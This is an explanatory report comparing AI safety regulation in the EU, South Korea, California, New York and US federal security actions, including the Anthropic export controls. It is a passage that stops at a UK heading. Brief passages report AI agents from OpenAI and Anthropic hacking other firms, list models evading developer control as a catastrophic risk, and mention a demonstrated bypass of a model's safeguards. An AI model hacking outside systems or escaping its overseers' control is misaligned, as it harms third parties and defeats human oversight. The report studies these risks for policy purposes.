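Article 55 adds four duties for the developer of a model with systemic risk:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, a part of the Commission, without undue delay;
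- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Only the last of these is a cybersecurity duty. It applies because the model is powerful, whereas NIS2 protects a model's weights only if the developer belongs to a listed category. The other three duties apply even when there is no attacker. For example, if a paying customer could get a workable recipe for a nerve agent from the model, the developer should discover this in testing and address it.

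The fatal dose fits Article 55 less well because one wrong dose is not large-scale harm, though the same fault in a model that thousands of hospitals use might cause it. The AI Act's high-risk rules, which the EU has postponed, are more relevant to protecting a single patient.

### The Code of Practice and its legal effect

Article 55 does not specify how to evaluate a model or how much risk is acceptable. Independent experts wrote a Code of Practice to fill in these details, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the Code's signatories.

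The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs it agrees to write a framework for managing these risks and to decide in advance how much risk it will accept. It then examines each model for at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of human control. It reports the results and its safety measures to the AI Office.

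The Code is voluntary, but a developer may use it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55. A developer that does not follow the Code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*.

Following the Code doesn't guarantee that a company has complied. The Omnibus explicitly describes the legal effect of such codes as limited, because they create no presumption of conformity. A harmonised European standard would create one, so a regulator would have to assume that a company that met the standard had also met the duties it covers. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code and give it general validity across the EU, so the Commission now only publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate.

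China's standard for chatbots is also officially voluntary, but in practice a company has to pass the standard's tests before launch. The EU requires no approval before a developer releases a general-purpose model, so if the developer's tests are poor, the AI Office may only find out after the release.

### The AI Office's powers and fines

The AI Office usually starts with informal talks, which the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues. The Commission says the Office may use its formal powers if the talks are not enough. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three such powers, in order of severity.

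The Office can demand documents and information. If these are insufficient, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access to the model and its source code. The Commission can then request changes, including measures to reduce a serious risk, or tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A developer that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing to provide information or access can lead to the same fine. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum is €15 million, or 15 per cent of turnover, so the penalty could be proportionally heavier for a start-up than for a large company. Companies that use banned practices can be fined up to 7 per cent of turnover or €35 million.

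The Omnibus extended the Office's role to many AI systems that a company builds on its own model. For these systems, the Office can inspect business premises in the EU and impose daily penalties until a company complies. National authorities still supervise medical devices, so they would be responsible for the dosing tool.

The Office first used its formal powers in late August 2026, less than a month after it received them. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. The first covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and went to recipients including developers of some of the most advanced models. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined the informal talks. The letters were headed "Simple request for information", but Mätzler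 warns in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were not as simple as the heading suggests.

### South Korea's threshold and safety duties

South Korea's Basic Act on AI took effect on 22 January 2026. It regulates high-performance AI, high-impact AI, and transparency about generative AI. Duties on frontier AI had applied in the EU since August 2025, though South Korea may be the first single country to impose them. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials called the Korean duties a world first.

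High-performance AI means systems that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, according to *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley. The figure comes from the official notice of the draft decree and is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It is the total for all of training, although the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* gives it as operations per second, which would measure a computer's speed. Besides compute, the science ministry considers how advanced the technology is and how seriously the system could affect people's lives, safety and basic rights.

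The contents of the final decree are uncertain. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reported in December 2025 that the ministry would finalise the decree largely as drafted. But Digital Policy Alert's entry, *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*, describes the signed text as containing only start dates, a repeal and transitional rules. That would leave the Act's compute threshold undefined, so the entry may describe only part of the decree. A developer whose training compute is close to 10²⁶ FLOP may need to check the Korean text.

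Article 32 of the Act requires operators of high-performance AI to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. An operator can be a developer or a company that offers products using AI. Operators must also have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and must submit the results of this work to the ministry.

### High-impact AI and Korean fines

The rules on high-impact AI depend on use rather than compute. The *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), translated into English by Georgetown University's CSET, defines high-impact AI as systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in any of ten areas. These include health care, medical devices, energy, drinking water, nuclear facilities, transport, and decisions about jobs and loans. The government can add other areas by decree.

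A dosing tool would almost certainly qualify as high-impact. Its provider must manage risks, have a plan to protect users, make human intervention possible and document what it has done. Cooley says the provider must also "make efforts" to assess the effects on basic rights before building the AI into a product, which is weaker than a duty to complete an assessment. The Stimson Center points out that a system can be both high-performance and high-impact, in which case both sets of duties apply.

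Fines go up to 30 million won (roughly US$20,000) for each violation, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says*. Grounds for a fine include failing to give required notices, refusing an inspection and ignoring an order to correct a problem. The government has suspended these fines until 22 January 2027, but the duties already apply, and the ministry can already investigate companies, order corrections and suspend a service it considers a threat to safety.

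### Whether South Korea requires developers to evaluate models

Schwab and colleagues found that no jurisdiction in their sample outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but South Korea's Act may be an exception.

The closest provision in South Korea's Act is Article 32, which requires developers to assess risks. Unlike Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, it does not mention model evaluation or adversarial testing, and it leaves the detailed method to the ministry. The finding therefore holds for South Korea if "evaluation" means testing a model, but not if it includes any assessment of the risks.

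In practice, a developer could hardly assess the risks of a powerful system without testing it. The laws' wording matters more when a developer has done the work badly. If a company skips adversarial testing, the AI Office can point to an express duty to do it, while the Korean ministry would have to show that the assessment was inadequate without it or rely on more detailed rules of its own.

### One model under both laws

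Suppose the software company trains a new language model with 500 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) on 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the total is about 6 × 500 billion × 15 trillion = 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

The model's training compute is four and a half times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The company has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold, which could be before training begins. Unless the company persuades the Commission that the model is an exception, all four Article 55 duties apply once the model is on the EU market. Publishing the weights would not exempt the company from these duties.

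In South Korea, the same model is at less than half the threshold, so Article 32 does not apply. If the company trains the model on another 20 trillion tokens, that adds 6 × 10²⁵ operations and brings the total to 1.05 × 10²⁶. South Korea counts cumulative compute, so the model then passes the South Korean threshold too, and Article 32 applies if the system meets the other conditions.

The company also builds the dosing tool on this model and has a worldwide turnover of €2 billion.

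| | EU | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Model at 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations | Systemic-risk duties apply | No high-performance duties |
| Model at 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations | Systemic-risk duties apply | High-performance duties apply if the system meets the other conditions |
| Dosing tool | High-risk duties from August 2028, if it is a medical device that needs an outside check | High-impact duties since January 2026 |
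| Maximum fine for breaking the model rules | €60 million | 30 million won, for example for ignoring an order, after January 2027 |

A developer that doesn't test a powerful model therefore faces far greater legal risk in the EU than in South Korea. But if it neglects the safety of the dosing tool, South Korea's AI law already applies, while the EU's AI Act adds almost nothing to the existing rules on medical devices until 2028.

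### Delay, weak enforcement and light fines

According to Schwab and colleagues, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that the AI Act has faltered because the EU keeps postponing it, and that enforcement against leading developers is politically fragile. Leicht concludes that countries without such developers should focus on how people deploy AI.

In the Omnibus, the EU replies that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that starting on time would have raised costs and led to uneven enforcement. This is a reasonable argument for some delay, since a company can't easily prove that its system's accuracy is "appropriate" when nobody has agreed how to measure it. The argument is weaker as a reason to let existing products avoid the rules indefinitely. If Leicht is right about deployment, the EU has also postponed the part of its law that it could enforce most easily.

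The criticism of weak enforcement is harder to judge after only four months. The AI Office moved quickly, but it began with requests for information, the mildest of its formal powers. A bigger test came in October 2026. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other firms, and that lawyers disputed whether the Act covered such incidents.

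The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but Article 55 expressly covers risks from a model's development, and the exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab 48. If the rules are read more narrowly, the Office could have little power over a dangerous model until its developer releases it.

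Commentators also disagree about whether EU law changes models or only their paperwork. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and just write more documents for Europe. Others reply that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that separate versions for each market would be expensive. The reply is more convincing for the most advanced models, because a developer that trains a model to refuse requests about weapons has little reason to undo that work for customers outside Europe.

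Light fines are mainly a South Korean problem. A fine of 30 million won is trivial for a large developer, and from the list of finable violations, it appears that a company pays only if it ignores an order or fails in a formal duty, not if its risk assessment is poor. The government can argue that companies need time to adapt and that, as Yoo reported, it refused industry requests to suspend the duties themselves. The ministry can also suspend a service, which is a much greater threat than the fine, at least for a company with many Korean customers. But the government has promised flexible enforcement, so developers may doubt that it would suspend a popular service over a poor risk assessment.

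## State safety laws and federal security powers in the United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act or South Korea's Basic Act. Congress has debated several bills on advanced AI but passed none. States can generally regulate business and public safety unless the Constitution or a federal law prevents it, so California and New York have written their own AI safety statutes. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, argued that states had stepped in because Congress had not acted (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

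The federal government has used security powers to intervene. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. These actions affected companies much more than the state laws, which carry small fines. However, the state laws set out public duties, while the federal actions came with hardly any published rules.

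### Which developers California's SB 53 covers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 but the governor vetoed, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

SB 53 applies to developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, counting any later fine-tuning. South Korea uses almost the same threshold. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, exceeds $500 million. Smaller developers above the compute threshold publish a less demanding report, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill.

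The software company from the hospital example has a turnover of €2 billion. It would have no duties under SB 53 for its model at 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations, but all of the law's duties would apply if further training brought the total to 1.05 × 10²⁶.

A revenue test can miss a well-funded start-up that has a dangerous model and few customers. In the bill's findings, which appear in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature accepted that smaller companies' models might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

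### Catastrophic risk under SB 53

The definition of catastrophic risk has two parts, and a risk must meet both. The first part is about scale. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The second part is about what the model does. It must do at least one of these things:

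- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A model could do any of these even if no intruder had tampered with it, so SB 53 is clearly an AI safety law. But it doesn't cover the hospital's fatal dose, which harms only one patient. Even if the model's wrong answer to a doctor's question killed 60 patients, it would almost certainly not fit the second part of the definition. SB 53 also excludes risks from information that the public can already find in much the same form.

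### The published framework, whistleblowers and penalties

Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists the law's four main duties. A developer must publish a safety framework (required only of large developers), publish a report before releasing a new model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency services office, and report critical safety incidents.

In the framework, the developer must explain how it decides whether a model is capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. It must also explain how it manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally. California's law therefore expressly covers some risks that arise before release, while lawyers still dispute how far the EU's AI Act covers such risks.

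SB 53 sets no minimum test and no maximum level of risk. Developers choose their own, but they must then follow the frameworks they write, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company breaks the law if it promises to withhold any model that passes a certain danger level and then releases one. This gives lawyers a reason to keep frameworks vague, because vague commitments are harder to violate.

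The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. That is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. The EU's turnover-based fines are far heavier.

The attorney general also has to find out about violations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Act protects whistleblowers who disclose violations, or dangers to the public from a catastrophic risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. But the new protection covers only employees who work on the risk of critical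 safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a problem might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that Hochul had threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law. The compromise kept several of New York's own provisions.

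New York's amended law closely tracks California's SB 53, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and also puts the heaviest duties on large frontier developers. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to Davis Polk's summary, the final version instead requires developers to file disclosures with the state, publish documents on how they manage risk, and report incidents.

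New York's law differs from California's mainly in its regulator. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's Department of Financial Services can both make rules under the Act and enforce it. The department could therefore add detail that the statute lacks, while California would probably need another law to do so. When Hochul signed the first version, the governor's office announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These are small sums for a large developer, so the department's rules could matter more than the fines.

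### Three federal actions in June 2026

Each of the federal actions had a different legal basis, and a company would have had different grounds for objecting.

| Action | Legal basis | Stated reason | What was public | What a company could contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order on access to models, 2 June | The president's general authority, with no AI statute | National security, mainly cyber capabilities | The order, but not the tests or the final framework | Very little, since joining is voluntary and the order creates no enforceable rights |
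| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Export Control Reform Act and its regulations | Fear that users could get around safeguards | No official text; Bloomberg published the letter | Whether using a model remotely counts as an export |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, 26 June | An informal request | OpenAI cited the request | OpenAI's own statements | No formal order to challenge |

### The executive order on access before release

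The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) told officials to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark of their cyber capabilities. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

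The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, following the discovery that new models were unusually good at hacking. A model that was poor at hacking but could help a customer make a nerve agent would not qualify. The order is therefore narrower than SB 53, which covers both weapons and loss of control.

Section 3(c) bars reading this part of the order as authorizing mandatory licensing. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway, because the order invokes no statute that would allow it.

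The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the White House intended to keep it secret. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unpublished in mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered or who had access.

### The export controls on Anthropic's models

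On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular export. Such letters take effect at once, without public consultation. The department had previously used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

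The two sides disagree about the danger. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had shown officials a way around Fable's safeguards, but said the demonstration found only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Rozenshtein quotes David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, as saying that the technique could help make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The government published no evidence that would let outsiders decide between these accounts.

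Fortune (2026) reports that the department began to relax the controls on 26 June, when it let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5. It ended the licence requirement for both models four days later, and Fable returned on 1 July. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that the department acted after Anthropic agreed to conditions, including that it proactively look for and address security risks. In late July, Mythos was still available only to approved American institutions, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, which adds that the Federal Register, the government's official journal, published nothing about the episode.

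### Whether using a model is an export

Anthropic complied and negotiated, but a company could have contested the order on legal grounds. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds two main weaknesses in it. The first is that Commerce cited a rule on military intelligence users linked to certain countries, such as China and Russia, but restricted foreign nationals from every country.

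The other concerns the word "export". Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Fable's users send questions and receive answers, but never see the model's weights or source code. Commerce could reply that a rival might ask a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. But the same regulations don't treat giving someone a finished program as releasing its source code, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from the program.

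Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, considered the legal framework plausible and suggested another legal basis. If a model's answer contained information needed to build a controlled cyber tool, the answer might count as technology. This could justify blocking dangerous answers, but it is a weaker basis for blocking all use by foreigners, most of whom would ask about other things. Rozenshtein also notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators doubted existing law covered it. Commerce would have a stronger legal case regarding employees who handle the weights directly.

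A company would also have trouble getting a court to consider these arguments. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's decisions from the usual statute on judicial review, so a challenger would probably have to argue that officials had exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. A firm called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing in part that the models and their answers were "informational materials", which a different law protects from some sanctions. The department lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

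### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but instead gave it to a small group of partners and shared their names with the government. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not think such a process should become the long-term default. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

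No one has shown that OpenAI was legally required to agree to the request. Once it agreed, it had no order to challenge in court.

### Whether this is a licensing system

Writing for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, Adam Conner argues that these steps together amount to licensing, because the government decides when companies may release their best models and who gets them first. Conner also wrote the October article on the unpublished framework. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a writer at a think tank on the right also calls the executive order a de facto licensing regime.

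The government can point to section 3(c) of the order. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) describes a social media post in which the government also denied that it was overseeing AI models. Its position is formally consistent, because section 3(c) only restricts what officials may do under that section and has no effect on Commerce's powers under export law.

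In practice, the critics are mostly right about June and July. Anthropic needed a licence to offer its models to foreigners, and this requirement made it impossible to offer them to Americans too. OpenAI needed no licence but waited for approval, two weeks after the government had forced a competitor to switch off its newest models. OpenAI might have cooperated anyway, but it had good reason to expect trouble if it refused.

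The word "system" is less accurate, since the evidence comes from two companies in a single month. Unlike companies under a normal licensing law, Anthropic and OpenAI did not know when they needed a licence, what standard they had to meet or how to appeal. Rozenshtein writes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber capabilities. The government was also fighting Anthropic in court over a separate Pentagon decision to label the company a supply chain risk. Without a published standard, Anthropic cannot show that officials singled it out, nor can officials easily disprove it.

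Officials could publish the level of AI capability that triggers a review while keeping the tests secret. De Mooy points out that the government has long published thresholds for encryption and computer hardware in its export regulations while keeping its own assessment methods classified.

The companies and their critics agree to some extent that the government should have some power of this kind. Anthropic wants a statute that would let the government block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process. Bills in Congress would create such powers. One from July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

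### Federal attempts to override state laws

The administration was restricting models itself while trying to stop states from regulating them. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) and *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describe the main attempts. As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

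| Date | Attempt | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year ban on state AI laws, in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | An executive order to sue states and withhold some broadband funding | The Justice Department set up a task force, which must win its cases in court |
| March 2026 | A White House outline for a "minimally burdensome" national law | Congress has not enacted it |
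| April 2026 | The Justice Department joins a lawsuit against Colorado's AI law | Colorado replaced the law before the court ruled |
| July 2026 | A Federal Trade Commission statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill | Its Democratic sponsor is rewriting it |

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts the administration's approach with airline deregulation, in which Congress expressly prohibited states from regulating fares and routes. Without such a statute, the task force must persuade judges that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or with existing federal rules.

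The Colorado case offers little guidance on SB 53. Colorado's law dealt with discrimination by AI systems, and the Justice Department challenged it under the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*. SB 53 has no rule on discrimination, so the department would need another argument. It might argue that California is unconstitutionally regulating interstate commerce, which CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* lists among the task force's grounds.

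The FRONTIER Act is the more serious threat to the two state laws. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover two of these subjects, although lawyers could dispute whether existing duties are "new". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that would have limited the override to three years. Fiefia objected that three years "is a lifetime in AI".

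In November, Representative Lori Trahan, the Democratic sponsor, proposed instead that the bill override only weaker state laws and leave stricter ones in force. The Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats will control both houses from January, which improves the chances of Trahan's version, but they will be well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to overcome a presidential veto.

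The technology industry wants a single national law, arguing that companies cannot easily follow different rules in 50 states. That argument is reasonable for consumer products, which states may define differently, but weaker for the most powerful models, because New York has already brought its law close to California's. The case for federal action on those models rests more on the kind of risk they pose. Fiefia opposes a broad override but would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the country's governors took a similar position in November. SB 53 and the RAISE Act address those risks. If Congress overrode the two laws without imposing equivalent duties, the federal government would still have its export controls, but developers would no longer have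 to publish a safety framework.

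## Checking whether a technical framework is tied to a law

A country can have legal powers over AI and a framework for testing it without linking the two. When the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, it already had an agreement to test the company's models before release, as the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out. But the agreement was voluntary, and the department used export controls to force the withdrawal.

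### Five ways to connect a framework to a law

Governments connect frameworks to laws in five main ways. A reader can find out which of them applies by asking one question about each.

| Connection | Question to ask | Example | What a company loses by ignoring the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | Does a law in force name the framework, or tell companies to take standards into account? | California's SB 53 | Depends on the duty that goes with the citation |
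| Presumption | Does a regulator have to assume that a company following the framework has obeyed the law? | Harmonised standards in the EU | An easy way to show compliance |
| Approval | Does a company need the test results before it can launch? | China's standard for chatbots | Access to the market |
| Defence | Can a company that broke the law avoid liability by pointing to the framework? | Texas's AI law | A possible defence |
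| Purchasing | Do public bodies require the framework from their suppliers? | Japan's 2026 guideline on buying generative AI | Government contracts |

A presumption and a defence differ in who has to prove what. With a presumption, once a company shows that it met the standard, the regulator must accept that the company obeyed the law or produce evidence that it did not. With a defence, the regulator has usually already shown a violation, and the company must prove that it followed the framework and met any other conditions.

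A law's reference to a technical framework may have little effect. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to explain how they build national and international standards into their safety frameworks, but lets them choose the standards.

A framework cannot give itself legal force, so the evidence that it is tied to a law is usually in a statute, a regulator's rules or a government's purchasing terms. A standard that uses the word "shall" throughout can still be voluntary. Voluntary frameworks can still have informal effects. KPMG's *NIST Draft Cybersecurity Framework for AI* (2026) suggests that regulators may use NIST's draft profile on AI and cybersecurity as a benchmark when they judge whether a company took enough care. A hospital can also make a framework binding on a supplier by writing it into their contract.

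### Why a model can pass one test and fail another

Tying a framework to a law helps AI safety only if the framework tests safety. Suppose the software company from the hospital example hires a firm to do a penetration test. For two weeks, the testers try to log in without a password, read other customers' conversations and copy the model's weights. They fail every time, so the company passes.

A second team then tests whether the model could help someone make a nerve agent. It recruits 100 volunteers with no training in chemistry and gives half of them the model and the internet, and the other half only the internet. Experts find that 20 of the 50 people with the model wrote a workable plan, compared with 2 of the 50 without it. The model raised the success rate from 4 to 40 per cent, far more than any sensible limit would allow. This is a human uplift test, because it measures what the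 model adds to what people could already do.

Both results are correct. The penetration test showed that outsiders could not break in, but the volunteers did not need to break in because they were using the model as ordinary customers. The opposite can also happen, if a company keeps a harmless model on a server with an obvious password.

Red-teaming is an adversarial method that can serve either safety or security, as Schwab and colleagues explain. The term alone therefore doesn't show which kind of test a framework requires, and a reader should check what the red team is trying to make happen, such as a theft of data or a dangerous answer.

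### Federal testing in the United States

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* is voluntary, and a company faces no federal penalty for ignoring it. It covers how to manage both safety and security risks but sets no passing standard. A company that follows it still chooses most of its own tests and decides how much risk to accept.

NIST also runs the federal testing centre that most people know as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its name is now longer and includes "Super Intelligence". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that an executive order in September 2026 told agencies to use this term instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications.

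The centre tests for both safety and security. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it focuses on "demonstrable risks", whose examples include cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons but not loss of control. It also looks for backdoors in foreign adversaries' systems.

Developers take part through voluntary agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with fewer safeguards or none so that evaluators can see what the models can do. The results also indicate how well a developer needs to protect the model weights.

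The separate framework under the June 2026 executive order covers only hacking. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) describes the framework's tests as cybersecurity tests, but they are also safety tests in the sense that they measure a dangerous capability. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or disclose which companies took part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, volunteered that the company had submitted its Astra model.

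A developer that refuses either kind of federal test faces no set penalty, but it might reasonably worry about export controls after what happened to Anthropic.

### The NIST framework in Texas and Colorado

Texas gives NIST's work some legal effect. The state's AI law, in force since 1 January 2026, bans a short list of practices, such as developing a system that intentionally aims to encourage suicide or crime. The attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. A court can then impose a penalty of up to $12,000 for a violation the company could have fixed and up to $200,000 for one it could not, with further penalties for each day a violation continues.

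Morgan Lewis' *Texas Joins the Emerging Landscape of State-Level AI Governance* (2025) lists substantial compliance with NIST's framework as a safe harbour in its own right. The wording of the statute, Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), appears to be narrower. It protects a defendant that discovers a violation in one of four ways:

- through feedback from a developer, deployer or other person;
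- through testing, including red-teaming;
- by following guidelines from state agencies;
- through an internal review, if the defendant substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework.

On the natural reading of this clause, a company that follows NIST's profile closely has no defence if the attorney general first learns of a violation from a customer's complaint, while a company that has never read the profile is protected if it finds its own violation through red-teaming. The clause's grammar is awkward, so a court might read it more generously, as Morgan Lewis does. The law also presumes that everyone used reasonable care, whether or not they followed the profile.

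A company that ignores NIST's profile in Texas gives up only one of several possible defences. That defence matters little for accidents, because most of the law's bans depend on what a company intended. If a hospital's model recommends a fatal dose by mistake, nobody has broken these bans, so following NIST's profile makes no difference. Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* notes that the law focuses on how people use AI rather than how powerful the models are.

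Texas law cites "the most recent version" of NIST's profile, so NIST can change what a company must do to qualify for the defence without a vote in the Texas legislature. This keeps the law up to date but gives a federal agency some influence over a state defence. Companies that dislike a new version could choose another recognised framework.

Colorado's 2024 AI act was more closely tied to technical frameworks. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* describes a defence for anyone who followed a designated risk framework and took specified steps to find and correct violations. Manatt's *Colorado Enacts Law Regulating High Risk AI* gives NIST's framework as an example. The act also presumed that companies had taken reasonable care if they met its own requirements, such as making adequate disclosures.

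In May 2026, Colorado replaced the act with a law that drops these defences, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Companies probably have less need for the defences now, because the new law also removes the duty of care and the duty to run a risk management programme.

Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces the Colorado AI Act with duties that make no reference to NIST. From January 2027, companies that use AI in important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them, must tell those people and explain unfavourable outcomes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that a lawsuit by xAI may delay the start date. An older guide to Colorado law could easily lead a company to rely on a defence that the legislature has removed.

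### The United Kingdom

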